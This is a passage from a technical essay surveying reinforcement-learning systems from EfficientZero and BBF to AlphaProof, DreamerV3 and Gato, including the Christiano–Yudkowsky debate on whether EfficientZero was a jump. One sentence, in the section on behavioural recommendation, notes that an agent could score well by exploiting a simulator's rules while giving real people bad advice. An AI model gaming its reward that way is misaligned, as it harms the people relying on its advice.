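| Without summed rewards | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without the correction for old games | 147.5% | 83.6% |

All three matter, and the check on hidden states matters most. It also departs from MuZero's principle of learning only what the search needs, a principle that seems to work best when experience is plentiful.

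The averages again obscure failures. EfficientZero beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. Its score of 406.5 in Breakout is 1,406% of the human's on the usual scale and accounts for 54 of the 190 percentage points in the mean. EfficientZero reached 0.1% in Private Eye, 2% in Seaquest and 13% in Alien. The median is the average of the two middle scores, Pong at 117% and Qbert at 115%, so a failure in Qbert alone would have cut it to about 95%. If we apply Agent57's capped measure to Ye and colleagues' scores for each game, EfficientZero averages about 65%.

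### The best results since 2021

Later work on the benchmark has mostly reduced the computation required or extended the method to other tasks. EfficientZero searches with a learned model, which takes a lot of computation. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) reached a similar level with BBF, an agent that chooses actions directly from predicted values, as DQN does. They report that EfficientZero takes about 8.5 hours per game on four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores, while BBF takes 10 hours on half of one graphics processor and a single core.

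BBF learns more from its two hours of play by training on them more often. DQN updates its weights once every four decisions, while BBF updates them eight times per decision. A network that trains this often on so little data tends to fit its early experience too closely, so BBF partly resets its weights at regular intervals and relearns from its stored games. It also uses a much larger network, but enlarging its predecessor's network without the other changes made performance collapse.

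Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF's interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, was above 100% of the human score. They add that no agent had yet reached the human score in all 26 games with only about two hours of play. They also tested BBF on the other 29 games in their full set of 55, which were significantly harder. BBF roughly matched DQN on these games with a five-hundredth of the experience, as it had on the original 26. This is evidence that its design was not fitted to the original 26.

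*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero to handle continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, as well as button presses. In tests on Atari 100k and simulated robots, it beat the general-purpose agent DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed it as the best agent on Atari 100k. Agents that train inside a learned simulation of the game have also improved, but unevenly. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 156.6% and a median of 71.3%, both below EfficientZero's figures from 2021.

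Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) reported the most recent gain, a modest one, in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. They trained five BBF networks together and averaged their predictions so that the networks' errors partly cancelled out. This raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% but took about eight times as much computation. Both figures are lower than BBF's original result because the team had the resources for only two updates per decision. A single BBF network about as large as the five combined scored 72% and took even more computation to train.

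Scores on the hardest games have barely improved. In Alien, EfficientZero scored 1,140 in 2021, and the five agents that *NASDAQ* (2026) compares under the same limits scored between 728 and 1,183. The human scored 7,128.

### Why the costs are not directly comparable

Agent57 trained on 78 billion frames, 195,000 times as many as EfficientZero's 400,000. Because the two agents were designed for different goals, that ratio is not a reliable measure of how much more efficient learning Atari became in the less than two years between them.

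| Agent | Games | Result | Frames per game | Time at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 (2020) | 57 | Above the human in every game | Up to 78 billion | 41 years |
| MEME (2022) | 57 | Above the human in every game | Up to 390 million | 75 days |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 26 | Median of 116% | 400,000 | 111 minutes |
| BBF (2023) | 26 | Interquartile mean above 100% | 400,000 | 111 minutes |

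Agent57 and MEME could practise until they succeeded, so the amount of training they needed depends on the slowest game. EfficientZero and BBF had to stop after two hours of play in each game, and they could fail in many games and still have a good average. The 26 games of Atari 100k also leave out those that require long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Kapturowski and colleagues doubt whether an agent starting from nothing could solve some of the excluded games in two hours, and they argue that so short a limit encourages researchers to concentrate on easier ones.

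The table supports two clean comparisons. Agent57 needed 200 times as much experience as MEME, and DQN needed 500 times as much as EfficientZero to reach a similar average score on the same 26 games. DQN and EfficientZero are nearly seven years apart, so if the gain was steady, the experience required halved about every nine months. That rate somewhat overstates the progress in methods, because DQN's designers weren't trying to save experience. The newer agents did not save computation by the same factors, because they do much more work on each frame.

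### Was EfficientZero a jump?

Yudkowsky, who had argued with Hanson over AlphaGo Zero, cited EfficientZero in a related dispute with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly gradually on its way to transforming the economy. In a written conversation with Christiano and several other researchers in November 2021, Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". The gain was large, and it came in what he considered the part of AI research closest to general intelligence.

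They agreed on how to measure a jump. Yudkowsky argued that the useful measure is how much more experience the previous best method would need to catch up, and that "2.8 times the score" means little. The writer Gwern guessed that MuZero Reanalyze would need about four times as much. The benchmark scores imply a similar figure, assuming scores rise in proportion to experience, since EfficientZero's mean was 3.4 times MuZero's and its median 5.1 times. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, warned that Atari scores often level off, which makes such estimates unreliable.

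Christiano replied that his view had never excluded jumps of this kind. He made two claims about what usually happens:

1. When many people work on a problem and make steady progress, giant jumps are rare.
2. When a problem is worth a lot of money, many people usually work on it.

Together they imply that AI capable of transforming the economy will probably arrive without a giant jump. They imply much less about learning Atari in two hours, because that had little commercial value and a few small groups had worked on it for about two years.

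He also questioned how unusual the gain was. By his rough estimates, the experience needed had fallen 4-fold in one year, 2-fold in the next and 4-fold with EfficientZero, or 32-fold over three years. The average was about 3.2-fold a year, so EfficientZero's gain was only a little above it. Another researcher, who had charted earlier gains in data efficiency, thought the result was somewhat, but not extremely, better than the trend, and noted that the 26 games were easier than the full set.

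The previous leader on this benchmark was SPR, from a small academic group, which had outperformed MuZero with a mean of 70.4% and a median of 41.5%. SPR already trained its network to predict its own future hidden states, but it did not search. EfficientZero combined this prediction with MuZero's search, and Christiano guessed that an academic in the field would have expected the combination to do well. Most groups had avoided the combination because MuZero was difficult to implement.

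Yudkowsky answered that his own view could still be right. If nobody had worked hard on the problem for two years and a big gain was waiting, the last step to AGI might also come from a neglected line of research. Richard Ngo, another participant, asked why DeepMind had left such a gain to others when it regarded both Atari and data efficiency as steps towards AGI. Beth Barnes recalled that researchers had discussed the check on hidden states in about 2018, and was puzzled that DeepMind hadn't tried it. Shah speculated that it might hurt performance in board games, where DeepMind wanted to use the same algorithm.

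Christiano thought it quite possible that DeepMind didn't find the benchmark interesting. Most of what these agents had to do with their 400,000 frames was learn to see from scratch, which people don't have to do when they learn a game. He said he would be more surprised if DeepMind had made a serious attempt and failed. In that case, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of making big progress.

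The disagreement therefore depends on whether many people will work on the research that leads to AGI. Christiano accepted that his view depends on this, and expected far more work to go into that research than went into language models in 2021. I find his account of EfficientZero convincing because its main points can be checked. The earlier leader was a small project, and both halves of the method already existed. His general claims are harder to test, because one can nearly always explain a surprise afterwards by defining the field narrowly enough that few people worked in it. For example, many people worked on reinforcement learning, but few of them worked on two-hour Atari.

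Christiano tried to avoid this by offering to bet on future results in areas such as translation, computer vision and industrial robotics. Yudkowsky found it hard to name an event they clearly disagreed about, partly because he considered most of the future unpredictable. Christiano conceded that EfficientZero favours anyone who expects surprises slightly more often than he does. But he wanted modest progress on many other benchmarks to count as evidence on the other side.

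He said that a big commercial application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would make him doubt his view. He would be truly surprised if the Atari paper proved crucial to making reinforcement learning work for robotics. EfficientZero V2 has since learned to control simulated robots, which is still a long way from that.

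## The same methods outside board games and Atari, 2021 to 2026

Chess, Go and Atari were standard tests long before AlphaZero and Agent57 mastered them. From 2021 onwards, researchers applied the same methods to other problems, including poker, video compression and mathematical proof. Each time, they kept part of the method and rebuilt the rest. The more they had to rebuild, the less an earlier success helps predict how soon the next domain will be mastered.

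### Games with hidden information

AlphaZero's search does not work for poker, because a good poker player has to be unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who always picks rock will lose to any opponent who notices, so the safe strategy is to choose at random, with equal odds for each option. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) presented one method for games with and without hidden information. It combines AlphaZero's self-play and network-guided search with counterfactual regret minimisation, which the poker program DeepStack had used.

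The regret for an action is how much better it would have done than the player's actual choice. Suppose a player picks rock and the opponent picks paper. Rock scores −1, while paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The algorithm adds up the regrets over many rounds and plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. After this round, it would play paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. When two such players face each other, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

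In poker, the network takes in the shared cards, the bets and a probability for every hand either player might hold. The search alternates between updating regrets and adding new positions to its tree, and it chooses those positions partly by AlphaZero's scoring formula. For chess and Go, Schmid and colleagues reused AlphaZero's network design and input grids. They trained a separate network for each game, and their settings varied more between games than AlphaZero's did. For example, the starting learning rate was 0.1 for chess and 0.0001 for poker. They also reduced the 20,000 possible actions in poker to a few.

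The added generality made Student of Games weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go. When both ran 60,000 simulations per move, its chess rating was 172 points lower, which implies a score of about 27% against AlphaZero. In Go it won 2 of 400 games, even though AlphaZero ran half as many simulations. Schmid and colleagues suspect that regret minimisation is less efficient when no information is hidden. In poker, Student of Games beat Slumbot, the best openly available opponent, by 0.7% of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. The specialist program Supremus had beaten Slumbot by 17.6%. The result was clearer in Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a hidden fugitive around London. Student of Games won 55% of its games against the best earlier program, though it ran 400 simulations per move and its opponent ran 10 million.

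Student of Games partly answers Marcus's point about DeepStack, since it shows that one method can contain both kinds of machinery. However, specialized systems remained much stronger in Go and poker.

### Video compression

Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) applied MuZero to a commercial problem in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*. VP9 is a video format many streaming services use. For each frame, the encoder picks a number from 0 to 255 that controls how coarsely it stores the picture. A low number gives a better picture but uses more data, and the whole video has to stay within a target size. If the encoder uses too much data on a quiet opening, it will have too little left for a fast-moving ending.

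The team kept MuZero's tree search, its three functions and its training over five imagined steps. They replaced the inputs with statistics that the encoder collects in a first pass through the video, designed new networks to process them, and trained the agent to predict additional facts about the encoding. Without those predictions, the model did not learn the encoder's behaviour well enough for the search to work.

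The usual way to keep a video within a target size is to subtract a penalty from the reward when it goes over, but the right penalty differs for every video and target. When the team tried this with MuZero, the penalty was hard to tune and the results were poor. Instead, they had the agent compete against its own past results. For each video and target size, the program keeps running averages of the picture quality and of any excess over the target. Suppose the past average is within the target at a quality of 38. A new attempt at 38.5 earns +1 if it also stays within the target, and −1 if it exceeds it, however good the picture. Each attempt therefore ends in a win or a loss, much like a board game.

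On 3,062 five-second clips, the better of two versions of the agent used 6.28% less data on average than the standard open-source encoder for the same quality. It exceeded the target size on 16% of the tests, compared with 64% for the standard encoder. The saving was only 1.88% when quality was measured with VMAF, which estimates quality as viewers perceive it and which the agent had not trained on. Mandhane and colleagues tested the agent without search because an encoder has to work quickly.

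### Algorithms and proofs as games

AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. A three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, T, represents the multiplication problem. Any way of writing it as a sum of R simple pieces,

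T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R,

gives a method that uses R multiplications. (Each piece is a table formed by multiplying together the entries of three lists of numbers, u, v and w.) The player starts with T and subtracts one piece per move, and each move costs a point. If the table reaches all zeros, the moves are a correct algorithm, so nobody has to check the result separately.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49. The method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. Applied repeatedly to 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, it would take (47/49)⁵, or 81%, as many multiplications as Strassen's. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the multiplications needed for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 one from 80 to 76.

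AlphaTensor uses AlphaZero's loop of search and training, but Fawzi and colleagues rebuilt much of what surrounds it. Most versions of the game offer more than a trillion possible moves at each step, so the network proposes a sample of moves instead of rating them all. The team designed a new network that disregards the order of rows and columns. They also generated practice problems by adding up random pieces, which gives a table whose solution is already known. At the start of each game, they rewrote the table in a random equivalent form. AlphaZero had dropped this kind of symmetry technique, but it improved AlphaTensor's results. One AlphaTensor network handles all matrix sizes up to 5, and training on many sizes together improved its results, a modest case of transfer between very similar tasks.

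In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) also posed their problem as a single-player game. Their system, AlphaDev, searched for better versions of the short routines that computers use to sort lists, and found some that nobody had known. Sorting suits this approach because a computer can run a candidate routine to check whether it works and how long it takes.

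AlphaProof extends the approach to mathematical proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained it to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a command in Lean. Each move subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a proof splits into parts that must all succeed, only the longest part counts. If one part takes three more moves and another takes five, the position is worth −5, not −8. This lets the search concentrate on the hardest part.

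AlphaProof began with human knowledge, unlike AlphaZero, which began with random weights. Its network is a language model with 3 billion weights, which first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics. It next learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs, and then began to learn from its own attempts at problems. Another language model supplied these problems by translating about a million from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Many translations changed the meaning, but this did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. Learning from its own attempts took about 80,000 chip-days.

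For very hard problems, AlphaProof generates variants, such as simplified versions, and trains on them before it tries the original again. On two sets of competition problems, this raised the share it solved by 15 percentage points compared with a 12-hour search. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem in the competition. AlphaProof and another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached a silver-medal score, the first medal-level result for AI. They needed days of computation, far longer than the human contestants had.

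AlphaProof fits Hanson's expectation of growing complexity, because it needs a language model, human proofs, a translator and a generator of variants as well as the AlphaZero-style loop. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the same loop is central to systems for chess, matrix multiplication and proof. But AlphaProof is poor support for the idea that human knowledge is dispensable.

### DreamerV3: one configuration for more than 150 tasks

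Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) designed DreamerV3 with the opposite aim, a method that nobody would need to adapt. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, they tested it on Atari games, simulated robots, 3D mazes and Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

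Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

Here h is a memory of what has happened so far, a is an action and x is the current screen. The encoder q turns the memory and the screen into a short code, z. The predictor p estimates that code from the memory alone. Once its estimates are good, Dreamer can run the model forward without any screens. The symbol ~ means that the model draws the code at random from a set of probabilities, so unlike MuZero's model it can represent several possible futures. Other parts of the model predict the reward, the screen and whether play continues.

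Suppose Dreamer stands in front of a tree in Minecraft. It imagines 15 steps of chopping, and the model predicts that it will get a log and a reward of 1. A network called the critic estimates the reward that will come after those steps. If the total is higher than expected, training makes the actor, the network that chooses actions, more likely to chop. During actual play, Dreamer follows the actor without looking ahead.

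Unlike MuZero, Dreamer learns to predict screens. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters by switching off different training signals for the world model on 14 tasks. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its inputs, and less on learning to predict rewards and values. EfficientZero's gains from checking its hidden states against real screens also suggest that learning from the screens themselves helps.

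To use the same settings everywhere, Dreamer has to cope with rewards and images that differ enormously between tasks. Like MuZero, it compresses large numbers, in this case with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 100 into 4.6, 10,000 into 9.2 and −100 into −4.6, and barely changes numbers close to zero. For rewards and values, the network gives probabilities to a fixed row of numbers that lie further apart as they get larger. If two neighbours are 2 and 6 and the right answer is 5, training moves the network towards 25% on 2 and 75% on 6. The size of the correction depends only on these probabilities, so a game with huge scores does not cause huge changes to the weights.

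Dreamer also balances exploration against reward automatically. The actor receives a small fixed bonus for varying its actions. Without scaling, this bonus would be negligible in a game with thousands of points and overwhelming in one with very few. Dreamer therefore divides the predicted total rewards by their typical spread, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It never scales small totals up, because this would mostly amplify noise when it has found little reward.

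A third technique lets the world model use the same setting for every kind of image. Earlier versions needed different settings because a 3D scene is full of irrelevant detail, while a single pixel can matter in Atari. DreamerV3 stops training its code predictions once their error falls below about 1.44 bits, so training then concentrates on reconstructing details. When the team removed techniques one at a time, removing this balance between prediction and reconstruction had the largest effect. Each technique was essential for some tasks and made little difference to others.

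The claim that Dreamer uses a single configuration needs some qualification, because Hafner and colleagues chose the number of weights and the replay ratio separately for each benchmark. The replay ratio is the number of stored steps that Dreamer trains on for every new step it plays. The learning rate, discount and most other settings stayed the same.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Replay ratio | Weights |
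|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 1 | 32 | 200 million |
| DMLab (3D mazes and similar tasks) | 30 | 32 | 200 million |
| ProcGen (games with random levels) | 16 | 64 | 200 million |
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | 32 | 200 million |
| Atari 100k | 26 | 128 | 200 million |
| BSuite (small diagnostic tasks) | 23 | 1,024 | 200 million |
| Simulated robots, joint readings | 18 | 512 | 12 million |
| Simulated robots, images | 20 | 512 | 12 million |

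These two settings mainly control the trade-off between computation and experience, and they are much easier to choose than the settings that no longer need tuning in Dreamer. On the robot tasks, the small network did as well as the large one.

Dreamer beat PPO, a widely used general-purpose method, on all the benchmarks. It beat MuZero on Atari with 200 million frames, and on DMLab it beat earlier agents trained on ten times as much experience. EfficientZero still scored higher on Atari 100k. In Skiing, Dreamer scored −29,965, far worse than random play. Its fixed discount of 0.997 may be part of the reason, since Skiing needs a higher one. Each task had its own network, and Hafner and colleagues left training a single world model across many domains to future work.

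### The Minecraft diamond

Minecraft was a good test of the fixed settings because training takes so long that extensive tuning would have been impractical. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, build tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and dig deep underground, in a world that is different every time. Dreamer was the first program to get one without human examples or a designed series of lessons. It found at least one diamond in all ten training runs, while the three other methods the team tested found none.

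By the end of training, though, Dreamer found a diamond in only 0.4% of its half-hour games. Training took 100 million steps, equivalent to about 58 days of play at normal speed. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, according to Scientific American (2025).

The task was also easier than ordinary Minecraft. Dreamer earned a point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, so the rewards guided it along the way. It could craft an item with a single command and break blocks without holding a key down for long. An earlier program, VPT, had used a keyboard and mouse, but it learned from recordings of human players and needed 720 graphics processors for nine days. Dreamer needed one processor for nine days. Voyager, which relies on a language model, obtained items of similar difficulty through commands that engineers had written for Minecraft.

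### A learning rule discovered by computer

DreamerV3 was the third generation of a design that people improved by hand. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team described in *Nature* a system that automated part of this work. DQN's designers wrote the formula for its training targets, but the new system learned its own rule for updating an agent's policy and predictions from the experience of many agents in many environments, according to the abstract quoted in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. Agents learn games using the current rule, while an outer process adjusts the rule so that agents trained with it earn more reward.

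The rule also determines what the agents learn to predict. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) report on the project's web page, *disco rl*, that some of these predictions anticipate large rewards and how undecided the policy will soon be. No one had specified that the agents should predict either.

The Disco57 rule reached an interquartile mean of 1,386% of the human score on Atari, beating earlier hand-designed rules. It also worked on ProcGen, the dungeon game NetHack and Crafter, a simple survival game, none of which had been used to discover it, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). A second rule, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and was stronger still. Five years earlier, Oh, Hessel and colleagues had used only toy problems to discover a rule that achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari (*Discovering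 Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2020).

These tests are better evidence that one method can be general than Agent57's perfect record, because they use fresh environments. They also involve an unusual kind of transfer, in which a way of learning developed from some games improved learning in others. Each new game still needed its own network and training. The result supports Drexler's prediction that AI would take over parts of AI research, though people still chose the environments and the measure of success.

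A related Google DeepMind project searches for learning rules written as computer code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how the project used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs, to find new algorithms for games with hidden information. One is a variant of the regret minimisation in Student of Games. It discounts past regrets differently and outperformed the best existing methods.

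### What a domain needs

All these systems could try something, receive an exact score and try again, often millions of times. The rules make this possible in chess and poker. The VP9 encoder outputs the size and quality of every video it compresses, and Lean accepts or rejects every proof. Much of the experts' work was putting a problem into this form.

*SwarmRL*, a paper on controlling groups of microscopic robots, describes reinforcement learning as inefficient with data, and therefore mostly useful where data is plentiful and there are fairly few actions to choose from. AlphaTensor had a trillion moves to choose from, so the number of actions doesn't have to be small, but the need for plentiful data is harder to avoid.

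Even within mathematics, the checker limits which problems the method can handle. Lean's library did not cover Olympiad-style geometry well enough, so Hubert and colleagues left geometry out and DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for it. Video compression has a precise score, but the saving was smaller when measured by VMAF, which indicates that success on one measure may only partly carry over to what viewers notice.

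Trial and error is difficult on physical robots because a half-trained robot may damage something, and someone has to reset the scene and judge the result after each attempt. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, gives these reasons for learning from recordings instead. It introduces Dreamer 4, which learns a world model from recorded human play of Minecraft and then practises inside that model. Dreamer 4 played with a mouse and keyboard, and was the first agent to obtain diamonds without any practice in the real game. The method requires a large set of recordings and a model accurate enough to practise in. Minecraft is still a game, so the result does not show how well the approach would work on a physical robot.

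Human behaviour has no natural simulator either. *A digital twin-based comparative reinforcement learning framework for personalized behavioral recommendation* built a simulated population to compare several learning methods for recommending changes in people's habits. Simple methods did well in the short term but stopped improving as the behaviour became more complex, while DQN did better with large and varied populations. The simulated people followed rules that the researchers had written, so an agent could score well by exploiting those rules and still give real people bad advice.

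## Gato puts hundreds of tasks in one network, 2022

DreamerV3 could use almost the same settings for every task, but it needed a new network for each one. Eight months earlier, DeepMind had presented Gato in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022). Gato used a single set of weights trained on 604 tasks, including captioning photographs and stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato also learned differently from AlphaZero and its successors. It works like a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, except that some of Gato's pieces are button presses and joint movements. It doesn't search, and it never improved by trial and error. The team tested Gato on tasks left out of its training to find out whether training one network on many tasks helped it learn new ones.

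### Words, pictures and movements in one sequence

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each with its own number. Reed and colleagues found a way to fit everything else into the same sequence:

| Kind of data | How it enters the sequence | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words and parts of words from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 0 to 31,999 |
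| Button presses and other whole numbers | The number itself | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint movements, sensor readings and other continuous quantities | One of 1,024 equal bins | 32,000 to 33,023 |
| Images | Patches of 16 by 16 pixels | None |

Images have no token numbers because a small separate network converts each patch directly into the form the transformer uses for tokens. Button presses share their numbers with some text tokens, so the transformer has to determine from context whether a 3 represents a button press or part of a word.

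Suppose the agent sends a robot's joint a command of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. The bins divide this scale evenly, so

bin = (0.5 + 1) / 2 × 1,024 = 768

token = 32,000 + 768 = 32,768

Each bin is about 0.002 wide, so rounding loses very little precision. To act on a predicted token, the program reverses the calculation and turns 32,768 back into a command of 0.5.

Commands always lie between −1 and 1, but sensor readings such as speeds can be much larger. Gato first compresses these with the formula

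F(x) = sign(x) × ln(100|x| + 1) / ln(100 × 256 + 1)

A reading of 10 becomes 0.68, which falls in bin 860, and a reading of 100 becomes 0.91. The formula serves the same purpose as those MuZero and Dreamer apply to rewards.

For each moment of a recorded game, the sequence contains the observation, a separator and then the action. An Atari screen is split into 20 patches, so with the separator and one button press, each decision uses 22 positions. Gato's sequences have 1,024 positions, enough for about 46 decisions, or three seconds of play. A robot with six joints needs six positions for the action in each decision, plus more for its sensor readings.

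### Learning by imitation

Gato's transformer has 24 layers and about 1.2 billion weights. The language model GPT-3, released two years earlier, has more than a hundred times as many weights. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. They trained it for a million steps on 512 sequences at a time, or about 520 billion tokens in total. Training took four days on 256 of Google's TPU chips.

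For each sequence, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = −Σ m × log p(token | everything before it)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the recorded joint command was token 32,768 and the network gave it a probability of 0.25, that position adds −ln 0.25, or 1.39, to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to 0.69.

The factor m, called a mask, is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. The network therefore has to predict what an agent did but not what the agent saw next, so it doesn't learn a model of each environment as Dreamer does. The loss also contains no reward, so a losing move counts as correct if it is the move in the recording.

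The quality of the recordings is therefore crucial. Most of the recordings for games and robots came from specialist agents that had already learned a task by reinforcement learning. For Atari, an agent called Muesli practised each game for 200 million steps, four times as many as DQN. Over 51 games, that is about 10 billion steps of trial and error that Gato did not have to repeat. Reed and colleagues found it useful to keep only the recordings in which a specialist scored at least 80% of its best sustained average.

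Gato's demonstrations for BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which the player follows written instructions, came from a program with access to information hidden from the player. For the 3D world of DMLab, a single agent trained on 18 tasks supplied recordings from 255. Text and images made up the remaining 15% or so of Gato's training.

### Prompting with a demonstration

The same robot arm can do many different jobs, and Gato often cannot tell from the first observation which one the user wants. The user therefore puts a recording of the task, called a prompt, before the current observation.

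Gato learned to use prompts because a quarter of its training sequences began with a stretch from another recording of the same task by the same agent. Half of these stretches came from the end of the recording, where the finished result, such as a completed stack of blocks, is often visible. The rest came from random points.

In use, Gato predicts an action one token at a time. The program carries out the completed action, adds the new observation to the sequence, and repeats the process. As the sequence grows, the oldest tokens drop out of the 1,024-token window.

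A prompt of this kind mainly identifies a task that Gato was already trained on. Three seconds of play are enough for Gato to recognise an Atari game, but rarely enough for it to learn a new one. Reed and colleagues said that Gato would ideally learn new tasks from demonstrations in its prompt, but useful demonstrations were too long for the available memory.

### Results on the tasks it had practised

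Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and scored it on a scale where 0% was random play and 100% was the teacher's best sustained average. Gato scored over 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, about three quarters.

Gato's training was less varied than the figure of 604 tasks suggests. The paper lists 596 control tasks, and the other eight seem to be collections of text and images. Of the control tasks, 254 come from DMLab and another 110 from versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies learn to balance, walk or reach. Together, these two families make up 61% of the control tasks. Some of the Control Suite versions differ only in details such as a joint's stiffness or the size of a body part.

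The 50% threshold also means different things in different domains. If a teacher scores ten times as much as a person, an agent at half the teacher's level scores five times as much as the person. If the task is to put a peg in a hole, an agent that succeeds half as often as its teacher may be useless.

| Domain | Tasks | Gato's results |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | Over 50% of the expert score on 44, over 90% on 3 |
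| DeepMind Control Suite, from joint readings | 30 | Over 50% of the expert score on 21 |
| BabyAI | 46 | Over 80% of the expert score on nearly all |
| Atari | 51 | Average human score or better in 23, over twice the human score in 11 |

The Atari result is the most informative because the team also trained a network with the same architecture on Atari alone. This network reached human level in 44 of the 51 games, and its teachers had not reached that level in the other seven. The result shows how well imitation training can work and how closely the teachers limit it.

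Gato fell short of the human score in 21 more games than the Atari-only network did. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, since they had limited its size so that it could control a robot in real time. That is plausible, because Gato had to fit hundreds of other tasks into the same number of weights, and Atari games made up only about a fifth of its training. But the comparison is not evidence that training on robots, mazes and text made Gato better at Atari. Any benefit was smaller than what Gato lost by sharing the network among tasks.

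Gato's replies in conversation were often relevant but superficial or wrong, and in one sample it named Marseille as the capital of France. It did better at controlling a real robot. In a test with block shapes left out of its training, Gato stacked the red block on the blue one in 50.2% of attempts, compared with 49% for an earlier network trained only for this task. Gato therefore matched a specialised network, though both had been trained extensively on this skill.

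### Four tasks left out of training

Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data: swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart (cartpole), fitting a part onto a peg with a simulated arm (assembly), collecting apples in the right order in DMLab, and playing the Atari game Boxing.

The prompt was too short to teach Gato a new task, so DeepMind fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a limited number of demonstrations of that task. DeepMind compared four starting points: a network trained on all the other data, one trained only on data from the same domain, one trained only on text and images, and one with random weights. Each comparison required a new network, so DeepMind used a smaller version of Gato with 364 million weights.

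| New task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Best result | Second best | No better than random weights |
| Assembly | Best result, by a small margin | Second best | Worse than random weights |
| Apples in DMLab | Near the maximum | Near the maximum | Better than random weights |
| Boxing | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights |

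Practice on related tasks clearly helped in cartpole, assembly and DMLab. Training on all domains worked better than training on the same domain alone in cartpole, and slightly better in assembly. In DMLab there was little room for improvement, because the network trained only on DMLab already came close to the maximum score.

Boxing is the strongest evidence against the idea that Gato learned something general about games. A network already trained on dozens of Atari games learned Boxing less well than one with no prior training. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the training data. A person would also notice that Boxing looks different from Breakout, but playing Breakout would hardly make them worse at Boxing.

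Training on text and images may have helped in DMLab because its scenes look fairly natural. A network that has learned to describe photographs may already be able to pick out useful features in them. In *Gato's Generalisation* (2022), Oliver Sourbut proposed testing this by removing only the images from the training data. Sourbut also suggested that almost any training might make a network easier to train further, simply by moving its weights out of their random starting state. If so, some of the apparent transfer would involve no shared knowledge.

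Four tasks, only one of them an Atari game, are too few to estimate how often breadth helps. Sourbut made this criticism while playing devil's advocate, and concluded more narrowly that fine-tuning is fast after closely related training, slow without it, and sometimes slower after unrelated training. The cartpole result does not quite fit this conclusion, since the most varied training worked best there.

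### Stacking blocks of a different colour

The most striking evidence of transfer came from the real robot. Every robot recording in Gato's training showed the arm putting a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues wanted Gato to put a blue block on a green one, using shapes it had not encountered. They fine-tuned it on some simulated examples and 2 hours and 45 minutes of demonstrations, in which a person guided the arm with a 3D mouse.

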